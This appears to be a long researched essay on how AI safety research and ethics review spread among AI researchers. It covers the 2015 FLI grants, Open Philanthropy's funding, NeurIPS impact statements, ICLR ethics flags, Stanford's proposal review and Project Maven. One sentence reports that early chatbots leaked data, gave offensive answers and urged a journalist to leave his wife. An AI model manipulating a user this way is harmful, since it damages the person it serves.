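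He traced this reluctance to the AI winters, when researchers had learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. Bostrom's untestable argument looked to them like the kind of claim that had embarrassed their predecessors. The complaints about his invitation concerned who deserved to be heard. But being an outsider was only part of Bostrom's difficulty, since Dietterich could have asked the same question of a computer scientist who made the same prediction.

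Some critics, including Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also feared that promoting research on AI risk could reduce funding for AI. Atkinson accused the people promoting it of "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015) answered in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that investment in AI had reached record levels during the debate. They said they wanted AI research to continue, and that an accident that frightened the public was more likely to slow it down.

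### The 2015 letter

Russell's co-author, Max Tegmark, is an MIT physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit then run by volunteers. The institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI on 2–4 January 2015, which Musk attended, and then published an open letter. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies risks to humanity. Musk made his $10 million pledge on 15 January, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. By the time the AAAI's magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed it.

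The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was much milder than the warnings that preceded it. It does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It recommends more research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and says that researchers can start on it now. So a researcher who thought Bostrom was wrong could sign it without contradiction. Etzioni signed it, as did Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three pioneers of deep learning.

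In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, a post for the institute, Viktoriya Krakovna (2015) quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who saw little difference between the two sides. Both thought a few talented people should start work on the problem, and neither wanted to ban AI research. The signatures are therefore good evidence that researchers accepted safety as a legitimate topic, but poor evidence that they shared Musk's fear or felt they ought to work on safety themselves.

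Musk said he was giving the money because leading AI researchers had said safety was important. Respected insiders had endorsed the research before he offered to pay for it, which matters for judging his influence. But they had done so at the invitation of an institute whose leaders included a physicist and a co-founder of Skype.

### How a worry became a research problem

The Future of Life Institute invited applications for the first $6 million. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) limited the money to making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" and excluded work that aimed only to make it more capable. Priority went to research that would still help if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time. But applicants could qualify for this priority by solving a near-term problem that was likely to be a first step towards a long-term solution, so they did not have to predict or even mention superintelligence.

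The call divided its computer science research into four topics: verification, validity, security and control. Security meant preventing unauthorised people from manipulating a system. For each of the other three, the table gives the question behind the topic and a project that roughly fits it, taken from the winners listed in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

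| Topic | Question | A funded project |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Alex Aiken: proving that the software an AI system uses to reason about probabilities is correct |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Owain Evans: working out what people want from the choices they make, even though they often choose badly |
| Control | How can people keep meaningful control of a system once it is running? | Paul Christiano: having a system do what its human operator would have done, without consulting the operator each time |

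Bostrom asked what would happen to humanity if machines became much more capable than people. Aiken could write a proof, and Evans could compare a program's guesses about people's preferences with what those people said they preferred. Colleagues could check either result without having an opinion on superintelligence. In Gates and Burns's later pilot survey, the machine-learning researchers preferred technical material to philosophy.

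Dietterich's grant shows that a researcher could work on AI safety without expecting an intelligence explosion. He publicly doubted that one would happen while he held the grant. He studied how a system could notice that it had met a situation its designers had not anticipated, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. This ability would make a self-driving car safer whether or not an intelligence explosion ever happened.

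The institute also made it easier for researchers to move into safety by not requiring earlier publications on the subject. It said it wanted to encourage people to enter areas new to them. Reviewers would consider scientific rigour, originality and the chance of opening new lines of research, much as for any other grant.

### Who applied and who judged

The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported in March that about 300 groups had applied for a total of about $100 million. It invited roughly a quarter of them to submit full proposals, and in July it announced 37 awards worth about $7 million, including $1.5 million for a centre under Bostrom to study AI policy. Conitzer and Seth Baum, who later wrote about the dispute over long-term AI, are not disinterested witnesses because both received grants, Conitzer for work on moral judgement in AI and Baum to model how people might build superintelligence.

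Expert reviewers judged the applications confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked the finalists. The foundation Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the panel could fund more of the strongest proposals. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, joined the panel. He argued for 11 first-round proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would otherwise have failed, and four of them won grants. The donors let people with scientific training make much of the choice, though they had a say in who those people were.

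Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) also lists its staff's ties to applicants, who included friends, former colleagues and a housemate. It says the panel favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already working on AI safety.

The competition was less successful with researchers who had better alternatives. First-round reviewers suggested that proposals for under $100,000 had a better chance, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy that the money hardly seemed worth the effort. Some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy had not asked them for their reasons, but it thought the small budgets might be partly responsible and might also help explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Deep learning specialists had good outside options because companies were already investing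 heavily in the field, which later produced the systems people worried about most.

### What the grants produced

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the results less than two years later. The institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition and then joined the foundation, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising to him and would probably not have happened without the money. Another eight grants went to people and organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. Crowding out is a greater risk with these recipients, who might well have done similar work anyway.

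Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continued what the researchers were already doing. For example, a professor of software verification could present the same proofs as safety research by rewriting only the introduction. The number of safety papers would then rise without changing what researchers did or what they thought they ought to do. Open Philanthropy did not say how many grantees had done this.

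The competition may have had more influence through other funders. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter. Russell argued for similar language in one of the agency's calls for proposals, and the call included some. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell had more influence over government funding than it had realised. It also suspected a link between the publicity around the grants and a DARPA programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but had no evidence that one caused the other.

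### The price of changing a scientist's topic

The economist Kyle Myers has estimated how much money it takes to move scientists to a different topic, using competitions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. For each competition, the NIH set aside $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as therapy for opioid abuse. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, combined data on the money on offer, how closely each scientist's earlier publications matched the competition's aims, and whether the scientist applied.

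Scientists' choices about which competitions to enter can be used to estimate how much money it takes to get them to change research direction. As a simplified example, suppose one competition offers $2 million and another $3 million, and scientists are equally likely to apply to both even though the second is further from their usual work. The extra $1 million is then just enough to make up for the extra distance. Myers uses a statistical model to make such comparisons across many competitions, while accounting for how many rivals scientists expect to enter.

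In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated that scientists would expect roughly $4 million before changing their research by 30%, a common amount of change in his data. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large. He also found that targeted grants might still be worth their extra cost, because they attracted more productive scientists. An earlier version of the study, quoted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a smaller change at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding.

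Scientists cared much more about how close the subject was to their own than about how much money was offered. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. Funding for a new subject therefore mostly attracts people whose work is already close to it, which is what Open Philanthropy feared had happened in 2015.

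Myers also studied how winning affected scientists by comparing those who had submitted proposals of equal quality but had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the competition's aims, but both differences faded after four to five years. This looks like compliance in Kelman's sense, though the scientists may have answered their research questions and moved to other topics.

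The 37 awards of 2015 averaged about $190,000, around a twentieth of Myers's $4 million. If AI researchers were as costly to move as biomedical scientists, such grants could have redirected very few of them. But AI researchers may be cheaper to move. Myers attributes the high cost partly to biomedical scientists' long, specialised training. They may also need new equipment, samples and staff for a new subject, whereas a machine-learning researcher who turns to safety can often keep the same code, computers and mathematics.

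Other differences make it more expensive to change what AI researchers work on. A biomedical scientist who turns down the NIH has few funders of similar size to approach, whereas an AI researcher can work for a company. According to Transformer, the average stipend of a computer science doctoral student is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Experiments on the most advanced models also need computing power that few grants can buy. Myers's figure therefore suggests that small grants may not move established researchers very far, but it can't be used to estimate the cost of moving AI researchers. It also doesn't measure changes in norms, since a scientist can change topic without thinking that others should.

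His results suggest that a donor who wants to build a new field should look for people who have not yet specialised, such as first-year doctoral students, who have no published line of research to give up.

### Open Philanthropy after 2015

Open Philanthropy put much of its later money into newcomers. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that it started a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had given $330 million by 2023. It paid for courses, fellowships, conferences and academic research, and supported new organisations outside universities. According to Transformer, the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with very advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

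Researchers close to the foundation continued to turn the worry into publishable problems. The best-known example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others. Campos and Schiff credit it with helping to bring the subject into mainstream academia. Amodei and Christiano had taken part in the 2015 competition, one as a judge and the other as an applicant, and both later led safety teams at OpenAI. They had technical standing in the field as well as the support of donors.

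Governments also began to pay for AI safety research. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a grant programme called the Alignment Project. Transformer reports, however, that US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, which aims to make AI act in accordance with human values. Most US AI safety organisations depend on private donors, who often have strong ties to effective altruism. Researchers who lose such a donor's support therefore have few other sources of funding unless they join a company.

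### Whether the money changed norms

More people now work on AI safety, and more want to. MATS, a training programme supported by donors linked to effective altruism, received about twenty times as many applications as it had three years earlier. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how neural networks work internally, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" among students. The descriptive norm has therefore changed, at least among people entering the field.

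The views of established academics seem to have changed later than the funding did. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them considered alignment "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. If Krueger is right, years of grants and hundreds of millions of dollars were not enough on their own to make the subject respectable.

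Two other developments could explain why opinion changed when it did. One was that AI systems became much more capable. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the following months chatbots leaked data, gave offensive answers and, in one widely reported case, urged a journalist to leave his wife. Researchers who had asked Bostrom for data now had systems to study and, in Dietterich's terms, could run experiments on some of the simpler problems, though still not on an intelligence explosion.

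The other was that some of the field's most respected members began to give the warnings themselves. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Hinton left Google soon afterwards because of his growing concern about AI risks. Hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI companies then signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio had signed the 2015 letter, but it asked only for research. Both had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and neither needed a grant from a safety donor. The intergroup sensitivity effect would predict that researchers take insider critics like them more seriously.

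These explanations are partly connected to the donors' money. The Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had given his $10 million, organised the letter that Bengio signed. When interest grew in 2023, people trained in AI safety were already available to teach courses and advise governments, many of them thanks to Open Philanthropy's money. The donors probably did more to prepare a field that others could join than to convince researchers to join it.

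Surveys alone can't show how much each cause contributed. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, including about their support for safety research. But over the same period donors spent more, AI systems became more capable, and Hinton and Bengio spoke out, so any of these could have increased support. A better test would copy Myers's method and compare researchers who narrowly won safety grants with those who narrowly missed them. Several years after the money ended, researchers running the test would ask both groups whether they thought their colleagues ought to work on safety. The test needs grants that depended on chance. About eight of the 2015 projects received grants only because Open Philanthropy added money, but that is far too few for such a comparison.

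### Whether donors persuaded the field or built another one

Critics say that donors got around the field's resistance by creating a separate community. Krueger says safety researchers outside universities told him they did not publish at machine-learning conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy and none of them wanted to write one. Many publish on LessWrong, an internet forum where members comment on posts but there is no formal peer review. Researchers who work on language have complained that newcomers from this community rediscover methods already in the literature. Campos and Schiff cite earlier critics who called the community a "near-monoculture".

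Researchers in the separate community reply mainly that universities are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Adam Gleave, the founder of the non-profit FAR.AI, said that computer science departments aren't set up to support training the largest models. Campos and Schiff add that donors arrived before universities offered courses or degrees in AI safety, so the donors had to back people without the usual credentials.

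These replies explain why donors paid for separate institutions, but not why those institutions should stay separate from universities now that students there want to study the subject. A norm can't spread to AI researchers in general unless the people who review papers and hire professors accept it, and they are unlikely to do so if they never see the institutions' work.

Critics also complain that donors steer research towards their own priorities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the detailed study of what happens inside a neural network) "misguided". He attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of associated grantmakers. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

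Other people who work on present harms share Kate Crawford's 2016 objection that the donors' priorities draw money and attention away from their own. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) presents this complaint as part of a stereotype of the two sides, and notes that some people concerned with long-term risk deny there is any imbalance. Conitzer saw a similar problem in 2016, when someone at a scientific meeting proposed spending 10% of the AI research budget on AI's effects on society. He thought taking money from existing research was unlikely to make AI researchers like the people who raised such concerns. Musk's grants at least avoided this problem, because they added to the field's budget.

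Donors and grantees also disagree about what to support. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and critics within the safety community say the grant helped the company speed up AI and so increased the danger. The grant's defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the foundation may have gained some influence over the company's attention to safety. Some safety researchers want to use advanced AI to automate their own work, while others want to halt its development. These disputes count against the charge that donors imposed a single view, though all sides take extreme risks from AI seriously.

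The charge of separateness applies least to the 2015 competition. Most of its money went to people outside effective altruism, many of them professors, and independent reviewers judged their proposals. Two of the winners, Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, were then presidents of major AI societies. They could take the results back to colleagues who would never have read LessWrong. Rossi said the programme filled a gap in international funding.

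## Ethics statements required by NeurIPS and by a Stanford grant programme

The donors of 2015 paid researchers who chose to work on AI safety, and asked nothing of anyone else. In 2020, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) began requiring everyone who submitted a paper, whatever its topic, to discuss its possible effects on society. That year, a Stanford University grant programme also began withholding money from AI researchers until they had explained what harm their projects might do and how they would reduce it.

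Researchers could avoid the NeurIPS requirement by submitting to another conference, and Stanford professors could avoid the grant programme's by applying to a government agency instead. But a NeurIPS paper helps a career, and most professors need grants, so few had a reason to go elsewhere to avoid writing a page.

### What NeurIPS required in 2020

NeurIPS's new rule required each paper to include a section on its "broader impact", covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*). Researchers with a better method for recognising faces, for example, might write that it could help to find missing children and also help a government to track dissidents. Those doing very theoretical work could write that the question did not apply to them.

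Reviewers checked whether the broader impact section was adequate, but the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of it. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. The organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers. Of the thirteen papers sent, NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the broader impact section or removed problematic datasets.

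The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year, so the advisers saw about one in every 700. More than 13 papers may have raised ethical problems, because flagged papers with weak technical reviews never reached the advisers. The seven conditional acceptances also group together changes to the research, such as removing a dataset, and rewrites of the impact section, which may have changed only how the research was described.

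### How authors responded

Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, who worked at the Canadian company Element AI, used an anonymous survey to ask researchers what they thought of the rule. They shared the survey on social media and in researchers' online groups. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports 50 responses, 37 of them from people who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS.

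Most of those 37 spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than three-quarters believed that the conference had ignored the statements when it chose papers. Almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge the statements, yet 16 of the 37 were confident that their own was good enough, perhaps because they didn't expect anyone to enforce the requirement.

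Some respondents were nonchalant or scornful. One admitted to not having been "particularly rigorous about it", and another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others complained that the requirement added to the burden on overworked researchers, or expected future authors to take their statements from earlier papers. But some said the exercise was valuable because it made researchers think about the effects of their work. Several who did not object to the aim felt unqualified to predict those effects.

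Overall, 56% of respondents disagreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, though they may still have wanted a requirement, perhaps one that asked a narrower question. The survey can't show how common these attitudes were, because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer an online survey, and the 37 respondents were a tiny fraction of the people who submitted papers.

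The statements themselves give a fuller picture of what authors did. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected them from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS published in 2020. The average statement was 169 words long, close to the 191 words of an example that the organisers had provided. The shortest said only "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. About 10% of papers opted out, and the rate depended heavily on the subject:

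| Main subject of paper | Opted out | Average length of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

Three-quarters of theory papers included some discussion of impact, although the organisers had said that very theoretical work could skip it. Some researchers may have been interested in the question, and others may have written a paragraph to be safe because they did not know what reviewers would expect.

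Authors also used more positive language than negative. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". Word counts are a crude measure because an author can mention a risk only to dismiss it. In an earlier study, Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements instead. They found that authors discussed effects on privacy, jobs and the environment, among others, and sometimes recommended ways to reduce harm.

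Some authors evidently took the task seriously. But readers can't tell from a statement whether its author believed it, because someone who only wanted to satisfy the reviewers could have written the same paragraph as someone who had worried about the problem for months. Both would also have written it after finishing the research.

### The checklist that replaced the statement

NeurIPS dropped the separate section after one year. The 2021 chairs had consulted a survey of authors, a workshop and other research communities, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) announced that authors would instead answer a list of questions about responsible research, including whether others could reproduce their results. One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal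 impacts of your work?" Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable, and could add a sentence or two of justification (NeurIPS, 2021).

The new question was only about harm, so authors could no longer satisfy it by listing benefits. But they could avoid it more easily, because they were allowed to answer "no". Any discussion of harm also now counted towards the page limit, unlike the 2020 section. The chairs raised the limit, but a paragraph about misuse still took up space that authors could have used for results.

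At the same time, NeurIPS expanded its separate ethics review. It recruited 105 reviewers from many disciplines and wanted them to do more than catch unethical papers before publication.

NeurIPS still requires the checklist in 2026 and rejects papers that omit it before they reach reviewers. In its conference handbook, NeurIPS (2026) says that authors should consider possible harm but do not need a section on broader impacts. It tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that authors generally deserve credit for being open about limitations and possible harm.

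NeurIPS now also has a code of ethics, which covers subjects such as consent, privacy and surveillance. It excludes research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Reviewers can flag possible violations for an ethics committee to comment on. The committee can't reject a paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can, however good the science is.

NeurIPS organisers have kept asking authors about potential harm for six years, under different chairs. Two other leading conferences, ICML and ICLR, have also introduced ethics procedures. Asking about harm has become normal for people who run conferences. This is weaker evidence that authors' norms have changed, because authors have to answer the question to publish.

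### What authors do after the reviewers have gone

A later study, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), examined what authors do when reviewers who raised an ethical objection no longer have power over them. It used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) because the conference publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. The researchers found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns between 2022 and 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

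The team searched for later public versions of those papers and confirmed 446 by reading each pair. Four researchers then compared the parts that the ethical concern was about:

| What authors changed | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms or limitations | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

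Changes in the last group included removing identifying information, adding safety evaluations and obtaining consent. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. They found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, and that some of these were missing from the next version. This fits Kelman's description of compliance as dependent on surveillance.

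In most of those 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the others discussed technical matters. An author who sees this could reasonably conclude that most colleagues don't mind, so a single objection is far from an injunctive norm. The author can also ignore it without much risk, because the next conference will assign new reviewers, who may not notice the problem.

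Three authors agreed to be interviewed. One called peer review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research. Another accepted several of the reviewers' concerns as fair, but thought the main criticism was about presentation. That author's team cut the disputed material and recruited 5,000 people for another round of labelling, so authors will sometimes do a lot of work to publish a paper without accepting that they did anything wrong.

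The 17% figure may overstate or understate the effect of the objections. Authors revise papers for many reasons, and without a comparison group of unflagged papers, the study can't show how many of the 76 would have changed anyway. But the 446 papers are only about a quarter of those that authors withdrew or ICLR rejected, and some of the missing authors may have abandoned a project because of the objection, a bigger change than any revision. The study also didn't assess whether the objections were right, and an author who ignores a mistaken objection has done nothing wrong.

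Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags, in confidence, when they resubmit a paper, so that they can't escape an objection by changing conferences. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to look at the concern. This would extend the surveillance, so it might produce more changes without making authors any more convinced. Nishi and colleagues also suggest reviewing ethics before researchers collect their data, which Stanford was already doing.

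### How Stanford reviews a proposal

American universities have institutional review boards, committees that protect research participants. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the research findings. A project with no human participants can therefore go without ethical review even if its results could harm millions of people.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the Ethics and Society Review, which they created to fill this gap. They tied it to grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) because funding gives a university a rare moment of leverage over researchers. The process has six steps:

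1. Researchers send HAI a statement of a page or more with their proposal. It describes the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. It then sets out principles for reducing those risks and explains how the project's design follows them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on their merits as usual and forwards those it would like to fund.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rate their level of concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The researchers see the comments but not the rating.
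4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It decides which projects can go ahead and which researchers need to reply.
5. Those researchers answer the panel's questions by email or in a meeting, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied. In rare cases it can recommend against funding.
6. The panel sends its recommendation to HAI, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

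One of the larger proposals was for AI tutors. The panel asked whose data the researchers would collect, whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students on a course would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, to test them with diverse groups and to work with experts on fairness in education. They could still make these choices because they had not yet built the system.

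Other researchers promised less. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work knew that employers or governments might use them to spy on people, but its statement named no specific safeguards. After the panel objected, the team explained how it would protect its own data but still did not address what might happen once a company sold the technology. The panel approved the project after the team also promised to explain the design's privacy features in all its papers. In the ICLR study, a change of that kind would have counted as mostly rewording.

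The table sets the two requirements side by side.

| | NeurIPS in 2020 | NeurIPS in 2026 | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| When researchers answer | After the research | After the research | Before the funding |
| What they must provide | A section on good and bad effects, or a reason to omit it | A completed checklist | A statement of risks and plans to reduce them |
| Who comments on ethics | Paper reviewers, and advisers for a few papers | Paper reviewers, and an ethics committee for flagged papers | At least two professors for each proposal HAI wants to fund |
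| Strongest penalty | Rejection of the paper | Rejection of the paper, or sanctions for breaking the code | No grant |

### Results of the Stanford pilot

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals that HAI wanted to fund. It asked for a reply from the researchers on all six large projects and on 10 of the 35 projects seeking smaller seed grants. Three of the seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, so it never used its strongest sanction. For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panel members had raised ethical issues that the researchers had not mentioned.

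Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects. Of the 23 who responded, 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their project. Even if it had influenced none of the other 12 projects, that would be more than a third of the total. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked to reply would do so only if HAI required it.

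In interviews with 16 researchers from 15 of the projects, only four could name a concrete change they had made. One, who was studying sensors in buildings, was considering rebuilding the project around privacy protection. Six others said it was too early to point to a change but expected the review to affect their work. Five saw no effect, and one had already collected the data that the panel asked about.

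These answers may be too favourable, because the researchers were judging a panel they might face again when they next sought money from HAI. Bernstein and colleagues reduced this problem by using interviewers who were on neither the panel nor the funding programme's faculty. One of the study's authors, a dean who supervised some of the participants, did not analyse the responses. But nobody compared the researchers' accounts with what they later built. Some of the researchers had applied partly because of the ethics review, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than most AI researchers are.

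The interviews also suggest that concern for reputation can motivate researchers, a motive between obedience and conviction. An engineer said that the team had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. Most of the NeurIPS authors in the survey had spent about two hours at most, but the Stanford team knew that at least two professors would read and comment on the result. Concern for reputation can make people think hard about a problem, and some of them may then come to care about it. A medical researcher told the interviewers that the review had sparked an interest in research ethics and a wish to learn more.

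### What happened at Stanford later

The review continued after its pilot. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. The most common risks were bias (80% of the projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). The call for proposals in Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025) still included the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria.

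The letter, signed by Bernstein and others who run the review, also claimed that the review encourages an ethical way of thinking that influences researchers' later projects. It offered no measurements to support this, but it described a suggestive case. While using the examples in the panel's instructions, a team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised that others could use its program to design poisons. After the panel asked for stronger safeguards, the researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help.

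One team did more than the grant required, as we would expect if its members had internalised the norm. But the people who run the review picked this example, and one team out of more than 160 proposals can't show what researchers usually do.

### What a better test would need

Everyone who submitted a paper to NeurIPS in 2020 faced the same rule, and the Stanford panel reviewed every proposal that HAI wanted to fund, so there was no similar group of exempt researchers to compare them with. Public concern about AI was also growing during these years, and it could have led authors to write more about harm even without a rule.

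Conference papers, at least, are public, so researchers could count how many discussed harm before 2020, during the year of the separate section, and after authors had to fit the discussion within the page limit. If authors kept writing about harm when it took up limited space and they could answer "no" on the checklist, that would suggest more than compliance. It would not be conclusive, because the checklist still reminds authors that reviewers may be looking.

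NeurIPS already runs randomised trials of its reviewing process, so it could also send a random half of the papers with minor ethical flags to ethics reviewers and then follow the authors' later work. At Stanford, HAI could give some low-risk projects their panel feedback before the research began and others only after it had ended. The most useful evidence would come from proposals that the same researchers later sent to funders with no such panel, because a researcher who plans for misuse when nobody has asked about it has probably accepted the reason for doing so.

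### The National Science Foundation's older criterion

The National Science Foundation's "broader impacts" criterion is older than the NeurIPS statement and has more force, because it counts towards whether an applicant gets a grant. But as Stanford HAI pointed out in a letter, applicants are asked how their research could benefit society, not how it could cause harm. Applicants competing for money have little reason to mention possible harms unless asked. Stanford HAI recommended that the agency ask about both and add reviewers who could judge the answers.

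Asking researchers about harm may not be enough if they don't know how to answer. Prunkl and colleagues describe how a British funder experimented with asking nanoscience applicants to list their projects' risks, including risks to society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. The applicants later said they had felt they lacked the expertise. Those who considered wider effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Stanford's panel supplies such specialists, while most authors in the NeurIPS survey wrote their statements without them.

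### Whether it helped that the NeurIPS chairs were researchers

Machine-learning researchers themselves imposed the NeurIPS rule, and Prunkl and colleagues call such arrangements "governance from within". The idea also came from within computer science, where a group led by Brent Hecht had proposed that peer review should make researchers confront the negative effects of their work. The experiments on the intergroup sensitivity effect suggest that authors were likely to accept the requirement more readily from colleagues than from a ministry.

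NeurIPS authors may have been less suspicious of the chairs than of outsiders, but many were still indifferent. The respondents whom Abuhamad and Rheault quote complain about workload, speculation and pointless bureaucracy. None of them accuses the chairs of wishing the field harm. That matters because in Hornsey's experiments, doubt about motives best explained people's hostility to outside critics. However, the survey had no question about motives, and no outside body imposed the same rule for comparison. DARPA's officials were further outside the field than the NeurIPS chairs, yet researchers came to value its tests because the scores helped them with their own work. Few NeurIPS authors got similar help from writing an impact statement.

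Insiders may also find it harder to resist pressure to relax a requirement. A conference depends on its members to write and review papers, and the NeurIPS chairs loosened the rule after a year, partly in response to feedback from authors. Stanford's organisers also worried about relations between colleagues, and kept the panellists anonymous in the first round of comments.

The Stanford panel belonged to the applicants' university, but many of its members came from other fields, including anthropology, history and philosophy. Most applicants who took part in the study still welcomed their advice. The panel asked one applicant, who studied sea levels, how the team would share its findings with indigenous communities near the research site. The applicant appreciated that the panel backed down when told that living near an ice sheet did not make a community's sea level rise more. Exchanges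 like this, or the grant that followed, could explain the applicants' good opinion as much as sharing an employer with the panel does.

Reviewers at ICLR usually work in the same field as the authors, but authors still left most of the reviewers' ethical objections unaddressed. One of the three authors interviewed complained that "the CS reviewers" (those from computer science) had too much power over which stories people see. That author was submitting to a computer science conference but evidently did not see its reviewers as part of the same group.

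## Military work at AI companies and universities

Conference chairs and the Stanford panel asked AI researchers to think about the harm their work might do, whereas company heads and US defence officials have asked them to help with military work, which many consider harmful in itself. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 had little trust in national militaries. But armed forces have funded AI research for decades, including through DARPA's speech and language programmes, so the field has never had a single norm about military work.

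### Project Maven and the boycott of KAIST

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage as part of the targeting process, according to the Fortune reporter Nolan (2026). Google's partnership with the Pentagon on the project became public in March 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that 3,000 employees signed an open letter against the project that April.

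Google's leaders resisted at first, and several employees resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published its AI Principles, which included a pledge not to build AI for weapons but allowed other work with armed forces. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

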